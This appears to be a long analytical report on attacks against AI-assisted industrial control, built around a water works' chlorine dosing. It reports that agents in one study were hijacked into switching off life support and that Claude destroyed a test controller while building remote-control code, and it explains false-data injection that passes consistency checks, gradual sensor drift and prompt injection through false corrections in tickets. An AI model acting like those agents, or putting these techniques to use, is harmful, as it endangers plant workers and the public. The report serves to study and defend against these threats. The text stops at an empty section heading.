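The water works could run a useful drill at little cost. Staff could disconnect the gateway on a working day and check that the PLC switches to local control within 15 minutes. They could then turn off local control too, keeping the controller ready to resume, while operators on each shift set the dose from handheld chlorine tests. Running the drill for more than 48 hours would include the night shift, and doing it in the wet season would show whether the operators can keep up with changes in the river water.

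## How can false data or text make an uncompromised model act harmfully?

The handheld chlorine tests in that drill would also reveal false readings, which can lead a model to choose a harmful dose even when it is online and no one has tampered with it. An attacker needs access only to the data path to cause this and can do so without touching the model, its provider or the PLC's program.

The dosing model at the water works takes only numbers as input, so only false numbers can mislead it. A language-model assistant also takes in alarms, manuals and maintenance notes, where someone can hide instructions.

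### An analyser that reads low

Suppose an attacker makes the chlorine analyser read 0.8 mg/L too low. The true residual is 1.0 mg/L, but the model receives 0.2 and raises the dose until the reading reaches the target of 1.0. By then the true residual is 1.8 mg/L. The water still consumes 0.5 mg/L, so the dose has risen to 2.3 mg/L and the pump delivers 230 milligrams per second instead of 150. A more accurate model would not help, because it would only hold the false reading closer to the target.

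An analyser that reads too high is more dangerous than one that reads too low. If it read 0.8 mg/L too high, the model would cut the dose to 0.7 mg/L and leave a true residual of only 0.2 mg/L to control microbes.

If the attacker changes the value in the gateway, SCADA still shows the true residual and the 1.2 mg/L alarm sounds. The alarm stays silent if the value is changed at the analyser. Switching to local control would not help in that case, because the fallback controller uses the same analyser and would receive the same false value.

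A sudden drop in the chlorine reading from 1.0 to 0.2 mg/L would look suspicious, so an attacker could lower the reading by 0.1 mg/L a day for eight days. To the model and the operators, it would look as if the water's chlorine consumption were climbing from 0.5 to 1.3 mg/L, which a rainy week along the river could also cause.

### False readings that agree with each other

Installing several sensors and checking that they agree does not always catch false data. For decades, power grids have used hundreds of meters and a mathematical test to detect bad readings. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that an attacker can pass this test while introducing an error of any size.

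A grid's control centre cannot measure everything it needs to know, so it estimates the unknown quantities, x, from the meter readings, z. In the simplified model that Liu and colleagues used, the two are related by

z = Hx + e

where e is the meters' random error and H is a matrix that describes how the grid is connected. The control centre calculates the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, giving more weight to more accurate meters. It then works out what the meters should have read if x̂ were right, which is Hx̂, and compares that with the actual readings. If the size of the difference, z − Hx̂, exceeds a threshold, it assumes that at least one reading is bad.

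Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimate by an amount c. The attacker adds the error a = Hc to the readings, which is exactly the change the meters would have shown if the grid's true state had shifted by c. The best-fitting estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the difference is now

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the same as before the attack, so if the honest readings passed the test, the false ones do too.

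Suppose the only unknown were the flow in one pipe, and the water works had three meters on it, reading 100, 101 and 99 litres per second. H is then a column of three ones, and the best estimate of the flow is the average reading. The test adds up the squared differences between the readings and that average.

| Attacker's change | Readings | Estimated flow | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 101, 99 | 100 | 2 |
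| Adds 10 to the first meter | 110, 101, 99 | 103.3 | About 69 |
| Adds 10 to the first two | 110, 111, 99 | 106.7 | About 89 |
| Adds 10 to all three | 110, 111, 109 | 110 | 2 |

If each meter's typical error (its standard deviation) is 1 litre per second, untampered readings push the sum above about 6 only 5% of the time. The test therefore catches a change to one or two meters but misses a change to all three. With an estimated flow of 110 instead of 100, the PLC would pump 165 milligrams of chlorine per second. If the model did not correct it, the residual would settle at about 1.15 mg/L, just below the alarm limit.

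A common response to a failed test is to discard the reading that fits worst and test again. In the case of two false meters here, that discards the only genuine reading, 99. The remaining two, 110 and 111, agree almost perfectly, so the plant accepts a flow of 110.5.

An attacker needs to control only a small share of a grid's meters. In simulations on a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that controlling 10 was usually enough to put a chosen error into one chosen quantity.

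But the attacker has to know H. In the longer journal version, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out that a grid's layout often changes because of maintenance and breakdowns, and that normally only the control centre has the current version. The attacker also has to alter the meters, many of which are in protected substations, or change their readings before the control centre uses them. Even then, experienced staff might notice something wrong. The proof also assumes a linear model that is only an approximation for large grids.

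Later researchers tried to remove the first obstacle with "blind" attacks, in which the attacker infers the grid's structure from its measurements instead of stealing H. *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* (2026) builds on this work. At the water works, an attacker would have little to infer, since anyone who knows that three meters share a pipe knows H.

### Fooling a detector that learned what normal looks like

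Many relationships in a plant are too complicated to describe with a single known matrix. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks on records of normal operation to predict each sensor's reading from the others. The detector raises an alarm when the actual reading is far from the prediction. An attacker can fool these detectors too, and several experiments have measured how easily.

*Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (Xaviar and Ardakanian, 2025) uses recordings from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for research in Singapore, with 25 sensors and 26 actuators such as valves and pumps. The researchers assumed that the owner had completely protected the most important sensor, and that the attacker could alter only five others, each by no more than a tenth of its range. The attacker chose the changes by querying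 the detector, training a copy of it, and searching for small errors that misled the copy.

The attack cut the detector's F1 score from 0.85 to 0.38. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses real anomalies or raises false alarms. On data from WADI, a related testbed for water distribution, the score fell from 0.79 to 0.45. A second, newer detector also lost about half its score on SWaT. Protecting the target sensor did not stop the attack from distorting the detector's output for that sensor, because the detector relied on the sensor's neighbours.

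Replacing the readings of five sensors with random values was enough to lower the first detector's score on SWaT to 0.57, so part of this weakness had little to do with clever attacks. Xaviar and Ardakanian also worked with recorded data, so no controller reacted to the false readings. Their attacker had to know which sensors the detector treated as related.

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes two earlier experiments on how many sensors an attacker needs to control. In one, on SWaT, attackers could hide real attacks by altering an average of 2.87 of the 12 sensors that the detector monitored. In the other, attackers who replayed old readings did poorly unless they controlled at least 95% of the monitored values. Partial replay fails because the old values do not fit the current ones. Calculated errors need fewer sensors because the attacker chooses them to fit.

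An attacker may be able to cause harm by delaying messages, without changing any value. Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026), in *Baiting AI*, built a physical testbed in which a Siemens PLC controls the valves of a mixing tank. They trained two programs by trial and error, one to choose when to interfere and the other to choose which messages to delay. Late messages make the valves work inefficiently, which wears them out and spoils the mixture. The attack reduced neural-network detectors' detection rates by 17% to 28% when the attacker knew nothing about the detector, and by up to 99.95% when the attacker knew everything about it. The attacker had to be inside the plant already, between the PLC and its field equipment. Pasikhani and colleagues did not test detectors based on physical laws, which might have done better.

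These experiments attacked detectors, which raise alarms, and there is less evidence on learned controllers, which move equipment. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack on robots in which the attacker has only recordings of safe operation and adds a small error to each observation. Vakhnovskyi lists covert destabilisation of climate controllers tuned by a neural network among the threats to indoor farms, but argues this from the system's design. Attacking a simple controller like the one at the water works takes only a constant error of 0.8 mg/L.

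### Instructions hidden in plant documents

Prompt injection is an attack in which untrusted text changes what a language model does. It is possible because the model receives its operator's instructions and the documents it is processing as one stream of text, and it can follow part of a document as if it were an instruction. CISA and ASD's ACSC name prompt injection as a risk that AI adds to the ordinary security problems of OT.

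An AI assistant at an industrial plant might process alarm messages, supplier manuals, maintenance tickets and the tag names that label values in the PLC. An attacker could insert a sentence into any of these. A contractor who can file tickets, for example, can do this without logging in to the control system.

Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) report the most direct test on industrial paperwork in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*. They gave five language models six tasks, such as turning sensor logs and technicians' notes into work orders, or inspectors' notes into quality reports. They planted instructions either inside the source document or at the end of the prompt, and ran 3,000 trials. About two-thirds of the attacks succeeded, including more than half of those hidden in a document.

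The most effective instructions told the model that a fact in the document was wrong and needed correcting. They worked far more often than telling the model to ignore its orders, which worked in just under half of the trials, and they almost always worked in the maintenance task. Watson and colleagues suggest that a false correction looks like a normal request, since people often ask a model to fix a figure. At the water works, a note claiming that the analyser reads high could be an attack or a technician's honest observation, and the wording would not show which.

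The choice of model mattered more than the task. Three small open models followed more than 80% of the planted instructions, while a Claude Sonnet model from Anthropic followed about a tenth. Even that model accepted nearly half of the false corrections. The small models date from 2023 and 2024, so the overall rate probably overstates the risk with a current leading model, but it may be realistic for a plant that runs a small model on its own hardware to keep its data on site. Watson and colleagues also used invented documents, which the language models generated from templates and the researchers revised by hand. They counted an attack as successful if a marker appeared in the output and did not check whether the rest of the document was correct.

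*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested instructions hidden in computer security logs and found that production models now largely resist direct ones. That fits the results for industrial documents, where blunt orders were the least effective.

### Agents that can operate equipment

A misleading work order can cause harm only if a technician acts on it, but an agent, a language model that can take actions through software tools, may be able to act without a technician. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) explains how such an agent connects to machinery. An OPC UA server presents a machine's functions as methods that other software can call, and the agent calls them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to tools. The agent reads the machine's state, picks a function, checks the result and repeats until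 it reaches its goal.

Software for making this connection already exists. *IndustriConnect* (2026) describes MCP adapters for Modbus, MQTT and OPC UA that worked consistently in 870 runs, including runs with deliberate faults, heavy load and restarts. Those runs tested reliability, and an adapter that reliably carries out an agent's commands will also carry out one that the agent took from a poisoned ticket.

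Two studies tested attacks through MCP using general-purpose tools, with no plant attached. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025), average success rates ranged from about a fifth to about three-quarters, depending on the attack. Instructions planted in documents that the agent looked up, the closest match to a poisoned manual, were at the low end, though some of the more capable models were more susceptible to them. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) ran established attack scenarios with and without MCP, and the attacks succeeded 7 to 15 percentage points more often with it. The protocol therefore seems to add some risk beyond the models' own weaknesses.

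*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, 2026) tested language-model agents in a setting closer to a control room. The agents ran life support for four crew members on a simulated lunar base, with orders to keep them alive. From the seventh shift on, the agents received messages attached to their normal readings, which stayed accurate. The attacker could not touch the equipment, but used the messages over several shifts to argue that keeping the crew alive was not really the agents' job, for example because another station had taken over that duty.

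Of 720 usable runs across ten model versions, 35 ended with the whole crew dead and the life support still off. The result depended heavily on how the agent's original instructions described the channel carrying the messages. When they described it as a source of the agent's own assignments, Grok 4.6 and one version of GPT-5.6 switched off life support in every run with a lethal attack. When they described it as unverified text, Grok 4.6 never did, and the GPT-5.6 version did in about a quarter of runs.

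The newer GPT-6 models almost never complied, even when the messages came through the trusted channel, and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. Grok 4.7 complied every time on the trusted channel but never when the same text appeared to come from a fellow agent. Its recorded reasoning often referred to the base as a simulation, so it may not behave exactly the same way in a real plant, although it was no safer in the runs where it mentioned a simulation. Habdank also chose the attacks that had worked best in earlier trials, mostly against Grok, so the rates reflect what a well-prepared attacker might achieve rather than the effect of an average message.

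In 70 of the 90 lethal-attack runs in which the agent shut equipment down, it did so before any message had named that equipment. The messages described a situation in which shutting it down was the logical step. A filter that searched incoming text for equipment names or commands would have found nothing to block. In half of the 90 runs, the agent turned life support back on at least once, and in many of those it switched it off again.

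### Independent sensors and physical checks

The proof by Liu and colleagues also shows that an attacker must alter enough readings to keep the whole set consistent, so the owner should have at least one reading that the attacker cannot reach. A second analyser helps little if it feeds the same gateway as the first, because an intruder there can change both. A second analyser wired to a separate display, or a daily handheld test, would show 1.8 mg/L while the main analyser showed 1.0. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. For documents, Watson and colleagues similarly recommend checking a figure against several sources before it enters a report.

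Staff can check the chlorine analyser against the amount of chlorine used, without needing a second analyser. At a dose of 2.3 mg/L, the water works uses about 20 kilograms of chlorine a day instead of 13, and someone weighing the store would notice within days. Either the analyser is wrong or the river has changed. A storm can raise chlorine consumption by as much as the attack appears to, so the extra use is a reason to take a hand sample but doesn't show what has happened.

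A simulator can apply such checks automatically. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested one for language-model agents that control a simulated power grid. The software tries each action the agent proposes on a copy of the grid and rejects any that would overload another line or make an existing overload noticeably worse. The language model cannot influence this decision, so even an agent following planted instructions cannot carry out such an action. Each check takes at most 30 milliseconds.

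Suppose two lines are each overloaded by 10 units, and an action would change the overloads to 19 and 0.1. The total would fall from 20 to 19.1, so a check of the total alone would approve the action even though it nearly doubles the overload on one line. Zhou and colleagues' rule compares each line separately, so it rejects the action.

Checking the agent's actions in a simulator protects against false text better than against false data. Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker can rewrite everything the agent receives but cannot alter the simulator. In a real plant, the simulator would take its starting values from sensors. If the analyser read 0.8 mg/L too low, the simulator would show that raising the dose brought the residual back to 1.0 mg/L. A fixed dose limit in the PLC would still cap the damage because it does not depend on the analyser.

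### Signed data, and keeping text apart from commands

A digital signature lets the receiver check who sent a reading and whether anyone changed it on the way. If the gateway at the water works signed its messages, this check would catch a false residual inserted on the mobile link, but not one inserted at the analyser or in the gateway, which would carry a valid signature.

Sensors often cannot sign their data. Ten of the field protocols that Vakhnovskyi examined have no authentication, and some are simple electrical signals. An analyser that reports its reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps cannot attach a signature. *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (2026) studies a workaround in which an OPC UA server collects data from such older devices, but any protection this adds begins at the server. Even where OPC UA is available, *An Experimental Study of Machine Learning-Based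 Intrusion Detection for OPC UA* (2026) notes that plants may run it unencrypted for speed or compatibility. Signatures also do not protect against delayed messages unless each message includes a timestamp that the receiver checks.

For text, the equivalent safeguard is to decide in advance which sources can authorise an action. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that manage computer networks, allows outside text to serve as evidence about what is wrong, but accepts permission to act only from trusted records. At the water works, a ticket saying that the analyser reads too high could lead the assistant to request a hand sample, but changing the dose would need approval from a trusted record, which a ticket cannot provide.

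Labelling text as untrusted is a weaker defence. In Habdank's runs the label helped a great deal but did not stop GPT-5.6 completely, and it offers no protection if the attacker reaches a channel that the agent is told to trust. An agent also cannot ignore everything it reads. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 78 papers, notes that many real tasks require an agent to act on what it finds, such as the contents of a configuration file, and that earlier tests of defences neglected such tasks. Asking a person to approve each step is slower, but a few minutes' delay would matter little at the water works, where the residual takes hours to settle.

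The permissions of the assistant's account can keep it from controlling the PLC without relying on the model's judgement. If the assistant can read tickets and SCADA data but has no tool that writes to the PLC, a planted instruction can at worst produce bad advice. The numerical model can keep setting the dose because it cannot read tickets.

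## How common are these connections, and how often are they attacked?

Owners can remove an AI system's write access only if they know it has any, and many are unsure.

### AI with write-back

In the SANS Institute's 2026 survey on AI threats to industrial control, 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control, according to Help Net Security. Of the deployments in operation, 26% had write-back, mostly through a cloud. Respondents were unsure about another 26%, so the real share is between 26% and 52%. If the unsure deployments resemble the rest, it is about 35% (26 of 74).

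Most organisations had no such deployment. Even if every pilot counts as a deployment, about 10% to 19% of the organisations would have AI that can write to their controls (37% of 26% and 37% of 52%). Roughly 5% would have confirmed write-back through a cloud, as at the water works.

Help Net Security does not report how many people answered the AI survey, how SANS recruited them or who sponsored it. An earlier SANS survey, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), is better documented. It drew on 330 professionals, and SANS thanks commercial sponsors on its page for the paper. Security jobs were the most common among respondents, and 16% came from the information technology industry. If the AI survey reached similar people, it probably over-represents companies big enough to employ a security specialist and misses small waterworks.

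### Incidents involving outside access

In the 2025 survey, 22% of respondents (about 73 people) said their industrial systems had suffered a security incident in the previous 12 months. Half of those incidents involved unauthorised access from outside, and 38% involved ransomware. Christopher writes that half "began" with outside access, but the survey doesn't establish this. The percentages for the different types of incident add up to well over 100, so respondents must have been able to choose several.

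"External access" here covers everything from a vendor's login to a cloud connection. At most 13% of respondents had fully introduced controls such as session recording or real-time approval of each session. About a third had no formal central list of their remote access points.

A year later, 34% of 696 respondents reported an incident. If both groups had been random samples, the rise of 12 percentage points would be about four times the standard error, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it. But the results of a survey like this also depend on who chooses to answer, and the second group was more than twice as large as the first.

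The incidents also seem to have become more serious. Help Net Security reports that 72% of them caused downtime, compared with 40% in 2025 that disrupted operations. The share of respondents reporting an effect on safety rose from 8% to 13%, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

It is less clear whether outside access is becoming a more common route. The most frequent incident types in 2026 were ransomware and stolen credentials shared between office and plant systems, at 31% each. Outside access would have topped that list if it had stayed at 50%, so either it became much rarer or, as seems more likely, SANS changed the categories. In the AI survey, 44% of respondents cited internet-reachable devices as an initial way in, up from 33% in 2025.

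### Counting controllers on the internet

Internet scans for industrial equipment produce very different totals. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports about 134,000 exposed industrial control hosts (devices that answer at a public address) in early 2026, up roughly 4% from 2024. Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory found exposed equipment at 1.77 million addresses in 2024. Their count includes many building automation systems, such as those that run heating and air conditioning.

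Counts of particular controllers are smaller and more useful. Several companies published them after attacks on US water utilities in late July 2026 and a federal warning about Siemens controllers in August. They appear in Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026), Modat's *Thousands of Siemens PLCs Are Listening. So Are Threat Actors* (2026), Cheek's *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (2026), and CyberScoop's *industrial controllers used in water systems remain exposed online*, which reports a scan by Forescout.

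| Source | Date in 2026 | Equipment counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 30 July | Rockwell, worldwide | 4,148 |
| CyberScoop, on Forescout's scan | Early August | Rockwell | About 4,400 |
| Censys | 30 July | Rockwell, United States | 2,945 |
| Cheek | July to early August | Rockwell, United States | 1,610 |
| Censys | 30 July | Siemens S7-1200 | 4,117 |
| Modat | 20 August | Siemens S7, all series | 7,435 |

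Cheek, a researcher at the security company Flare, worked out why two careful counts of the same Rockwell equipment could differ so much. One reason is that search engines for internet devices label the same responses differently. Another is that the counts include decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Cheek found 42 supposed controllers, all on rented cloud servers, that shared one invented serial number.

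Many of the remaining hosts are not separate plants. Cheek sorted a sample of 434 US hosts into 285 groups by combining neighbouring addresses that probably belonged to one site. More than a third of the Rockwell hosts that Censys found were running mobile modem software, with the controller behind the modem. Connections also come and go, so collecting for longer finds more controllers. A single collection returned 1,512 after Cheek removed the decoys, and a month of collecting returned 2,810. Cheek estimates, with moderate confidence, that between 1,600 and 2,100 separate US installations are reachable at any moment.

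An internet scan would count the gateway at the water works if its SIM card had a public IP address, but not if the SIM were on a private APN. Either way, the scan would not detect whether an AI model sets the chlorine dose, so scan counts cannot show how many AI-enabled plants are exposed.

Telling owners that their systems are exposed is also difficult. About 70% of the hosts that Censys found are on consumer and mobile networks, where addresses are registered to the phone company. A researcher who finds an exposed pump controller may be able to contact only the phone company, not the pump's owner.

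### The water attacks of July 2026

Attackers have used some of these exposed controllers. The FBI and EPA said on 30 July that water utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July, and CyberScoop later put the number at 12 or more. Cheek says the attackers targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota alone. In Braham, they disabled the computerised controls and briefly shut down the well and treatment plant.

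The attackers connected to Rockwell controllers over the internet and changed their passwords and network addresses, so that operators could no longer monitor or control them. Some utilities had flooding, and some lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. At least one also found that someone had modified its control programs. The FBI and EPA do not mention any use of AI by the plants or the attackers.

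The agencies noticed that several victims had similar networks set up by third parties, which may have let the attackers repeat a successful attack on other customers.

### An AI model finds a gateway in Monterrey

The best-documented use of AI against a plant's connections was at the water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. An unknown intruder broke into its office network in January 2026, during a campaign against several Mexican government bodies. The security company Gambit recovered the intruder's files, and Dragos examined more than 350 of them in *AI in the Breach*.

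The intruder used Anthropic's Claude to plan the work and write the tools, and used OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data. When told to survey the office network, Claude found a server running an industrial gateway and a platform for monitoring and controlling equipment. Claude identified the gateway as a likely route to the control system, although the intruder had shown no interest in industrial equipment. It also noted that a single password protected the web console.

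Claude then studied the vendor's documentation, drew up a list of likely passwords and ran automated login attempts, all of which failed. Dragos found no further evidence that the intruder had reached the control network.

The gateway did much the same job as the one at the water works, and its console created the same kind of exposure as that gateway's administration page. The console had no second login factor, but its password held. If the console had kept its default password, as much of the equipment in the Polish attacks did, the result could have been different.

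Dragos concludes that AI saved the intruder time but added no new industrial techniques. Claude identified the gateway within hours of the intruder entering the office network, which usually takes people considerably longer, and it cut the time needed to write tools from days or weeks to hours. The methods were already public. Dragos also argues that AI makes prevention alone less effective and that plants need to monitor their control networks, a service it sells. In this case, though, a preventive measure was enough.

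### Scripts for Siemens controllers

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, published by the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA on 19 August 2026, warns of a campaign against controllers. The attackers find exposed controllers through internet scanning services and use AI to write scripts for attacking them. The scripts are disguised as ordinary monitoring tools and can read and write a controller's memory and control program. Manufacturing, energy and water are among the sectors the attackers have targeted most.

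The controllers had familiar weaknesses. They were reachable from the internet or poorly separated from other networks, ran outdated software, or had default or minimal login settings. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA think the attackers are testing their tools and preparing for later disruption. The advisory lists equipment damage and safety incidents only as possible results.

According to the agencies, AI greatly reduced the time and skill needed to produce working tools. It did not give the attackers a new way to communicate with a Siemens controller, because the scripts rely on a free software library that, as Modat points out, engineers use every day for legitimate work.

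Modat scanned for exposed Siemens controllers the day after the warning and found 7,435, including six safety controllers. It recommends treating any safety controller exposed to the internet as an incident in itself. Five phone and internet companies accounted for 36% of the total, so they could remove much of the exposure.

### What it takes to write a new exploit

The attacks on water utilities did not require a flaw in the controllers' software. Forescout tested whether AI could help with attacks that do, which are harder. Its researchers already had an exploit, a program that used a flaw in one model of WAGO controller to run their own code on it without logging in. They asked Claude to adapt it to a similar model.

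It worked, but only with a lot of help. One session produced an invalid exploit, and others ran out of working memory while following false leads. A researcher steered Claude away from dead ends, supplied pieces of the controller's decoded software and switched to a stronger version of Claude. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes over several days and cost $535.74 in model use.

Forescout acknowledges that, for now, the same researcher could have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. But once the main problem was solved, Claude produced two working variations within 12 minutes. The researchers then asked for a program that would give them continuing remote control, and one of Claude's attempts destroyed the controller by overwriting its permanent memory.

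Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint puts the cost much lower. He says attackers can now afford to study a single target because it costs "$3 and three minutes with an LLM" (Alspach, 2026, *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*). His figure was a remark, not a measurement, and it referred to examining unfamiliar equipment or a vendor's patch, which is much easier than running code on a controller.

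Forescout's result probably overstates what an attacker would need today, because it used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 when stronger models already existed. The cost was never much of an obstacle for a government or a criminal group, since one exploit can work on every controller with the same design and software version. The expert's time was scarcer, and attackers using newer models are likely to need less of it.

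### Knowing how to do damage

An attacker who can command a controller still has to know which command would cause harm. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) draws on Kaspersky's review of about 40 attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder forced open valves in a refrigeration system, and liquid carbon dioxide flooded and wrecked the compressors. The intruder could send the command easily but had to understand refrigeration to choose it.

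ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, was meant to raise the chlorine dose, but the function that should have done so only added text to a configuration file. A mistake in the code that checks for the right target also made the program delete itself before it reached that function. The code that spread the malware through USB drives did work.

The experts differ mainly on whether AI will fill this gap. Samuel Linares of the consulting company Accenture told Alspach that the new models could guide someone who knows nothing about industrial systems into doing dangerous things. In TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, Katell Thielemann of the research firm Gartner similarly argues that a model can absorb technical drawings and process manuals from public sources. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State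 mostly expects a greater volume of ordinary attacks, because those have been enough so far.

The Monterrey intrusion leaves this question open. Claude could recognise an industrial gateway and look up how it works, but the intruder never got far enough to need knowledge of pumps or water chemistry. The Siemens campaign is also still in preparation.

Surveys are also not a good way to measure how often attackers use AI. In the SANS survey on AI, 58% of respondents said they had seen "adaptive" malware designed to evade detection in industrial systems over the past year. Only 18% were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack, so it is unclear how reliably the others could identify such malware. Dragos says its investigations of real intrusions have not found AI that can disrupt infrastructure on its own. That assessment covers cases up to early 2026,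 and attackers may have improved since.

### Fifty-seven attacks with physical effects

The *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) counts 57 publicly known cyber attacks in 2025 that had physical consequences, such as lost production or damaged equipment, down 25% from 76 in 2024. The report comes from Waterfall, which sells unidirectional gateways, and the incident database ICS STRIVE. Peterson (2026), an industry commentator, praises it for publishing data on each case and for opening with the decline. Peterson thinks the number has stayed very small and changed little since 2022.

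Most of the 57 attacks have little to do with the connections at the water works. Ginter and colleagues include attacks that hit only office computers if production suffered, and they attribute a clear majority to ransomware gangs. Governments and hacktivists accounted for 14, twice as many as the year before. Two of the smaller cases involved automation exposed to the internet. In Norway, intruders misoperated a dam for several hours, and in Poland, intruders caused a short outage at a small hydroelectric plant.

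The true number of attacks is certainly higher, because the researchers count only public cases that they consider reliable. The Polish heat plant shutdown, for example, became public in August 2026, months after the report. The SANS surveys also suggest that many disruptions stay private. If 34% of 696 respondents had at least one incident and 72% of incidents caused downtime, about 170 of those organisations had some downtime, three times the worldwide public count for 2025. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, several respondents may work for the same company, and "downtime" can mean a single system going offline for an hour.

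The 2026 total may well be higher. Ginter and colleagues expected a rise because they thought the fall in ransomware was temporary. The July campaign against water utilities alone could add dozens of cases if they count each victim separately.

### Has anyone got in through the AI?

As of early December 2026, no attackers are publicly known to have reached an industrial process through the AI part of its control system. There are no known cases of attackers stealing a model provider's account to change a setpoint, feeding false readings to a working controller model, or planting text that made an assistant operate equipment. In Monterrey and the Siemens campaign, the attackers used AI as a tool. The attackers in the Polish case and those who hit the US water utilities used ordinary logins and settings.

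There have been few opportunities for such an attack. If the targets of the 14 attacks by governments and hacktivists in 2025 were as likely to have AI with write-back as the organisations in the SANS survey, only one to three of them would have had it. The real number was probably lower, since some of the targets were military systems or ships.

Investigators might also miss an attack. In the 2025 SANS survey, only 13% of respondents had fully included their cloud systems in security monitoring. If someone used a stolen account to send a chlorine setpoint of 2.0 mg/L to the water works, it would look much like a mistake by the model, and the staff might report a software fault. In the Takepoint Research survey, which Nozomi Networks helped fund, just over a third of respondents had controls to protect their AI against manipulation, and only 7.6% were very confident in those controls as a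 result of testing them.

Attackers have also had little reason to learn how a plant's model works, because thousands of controllers can still be reached directly from the internet, which is an easier route. Forescout thinks the more immediate danger is that an agent with permission to act on equipment will do the wrong thing, as Claude did when it destroyed the test controller.

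## Which network designs reduce the exposure, and what does each leave open?

The controllers that attackers took over at US water utilities in July 2026 accepted connections from anywhere on the internet. An owner can easily block that access because nobody needs it. The connections that the AI model and the vendor rely on are harder to secure. Network designs restrict them in different ways, and each design requires money or staff time, or removes a useful function.

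### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443 is an international series of standards for securing industrial control systems. Owners who follow it group equipment with similar security needs into zones and define which traffic may pass between zones along paths called conduits. A firewall on each conduit blocks any traffic the owner has not allowed.

On an undivided network at the water works, the PLC, the SCADA server, the engineering workstation and the edge gateway can all contact one another, which makes six connections. The plant needs only four: the SCADA server, the workstation and the gateway each have to reach the PLC, and the workstation has to reach the SCADA server. If the gateway has its own zone, an intruder there can no longer contact the SCADA server or the workstation.

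An intruder can still use any access the owner has allowed. If the gateway is allowed to write the dose setpoint, anyone who controls the gateway can change it. Zones also depend on the security of the device that enforces them. At the Polish wind and solar farms, one appliance served as both VPN and firewall. Two separate devices, with the inner one manageable only from inside the plant, would have forced the attackers to break into both.

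The design requires at least one firewall that can interpret industrial protocols, and time to find out which connections the plant actually uses. A cheaper option is a virtual local area network (VLAN), which uses a switch's settings to divide it into several networks. ASD's ACSC (2026), in isolation guidance published with international partners on 28 July, accepts VLANs between critical and other systems only as an interim measure, because an intruder who controls the switch can undo the division.

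### A DMZ with a jump host

A DMZ is a buffer network. Outsiders can reach its servers, and those servers can reach selected equipment in the plant, but no connection runs straight through. In their January 2026 principles, NCSC and its partners recommend that owners copy the plant's historian, the database of past readings, to a second one in the DMZ. Office systems and AI tools then query the copy.

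Remote users connect through a jump host, a hardened computer in the DMZ that a technician logs in to and works from. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide that five US departments and agencies issued on 29 April, strongly recommends using a jump host, partly because it can require a second login factor for controllers too old to support one. The technician's own laptop never joins the plant network, so malware on it cannot spread directly to the PLC.

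An intruder who hijacks the vendor technician's session can still do everything the session allows. If the technician can load a new program into the PLC through the jump host, so can the intruder. NCSC's "browse down" principle addresses this risk by holding that the computer used for administration should be at least as trustworthy as the system it manages. A technician's home laptop that controls an engineering workstation does not meet this standard, even with a jump host in between.

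The jump host is also another server to maintain, and CISA wants owners to patch remote access systems more often than the equipment behind them. A water utility with no IT staff would have to pay someone to maintain and patch it.

### Brokers and access on request

A jump host is one kind of brokered connection, in which an intermediary relays permitted traffic to the plant. Other brokers relay a session to a single machine without giving the technician a computer to work from. NCSC contrasts this with an undivided network that vendors enter by VPN, where a contractor hired to maintain one machine can reach all the others.

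A single broker can also replace the separate VPNs that vendors would otherwise install, so the owner has only one entry point to monitor. But a flaw in the broker can expose every machine behind it. If a vendor runs the broker in its own cloud, the owner also depends on how well that vendor protects its accounts.

With just-in-time access, operators switch the remote connection on for a repair and off again afterwards. If the water works opened the vendor's connection for four two-hour sessions a year, the login would be reachable for 8 of 8,760 hours, or about 0.1% of the time. An intruder who obtained the vendor's password between sessions could not use it until the next one.

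Keeping the remote connection closed until it is needed costs little, and a small plant can do it by switching off a router port. However, someone has to be available to open the connection when a pump fails at night, and CISA warns that staff may set up unofficial routes if approval takes too long. Plants therefore keep "break-glass" accounts, which bypass the normal controls in an emergency. NCSC says any attempt to use one should set off the highest level of alarm.

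Just-in-time access does not suit an AI model that sends a setpoint every five minutes, because its connection has to stay open all day.

### Connections that only the plant can open

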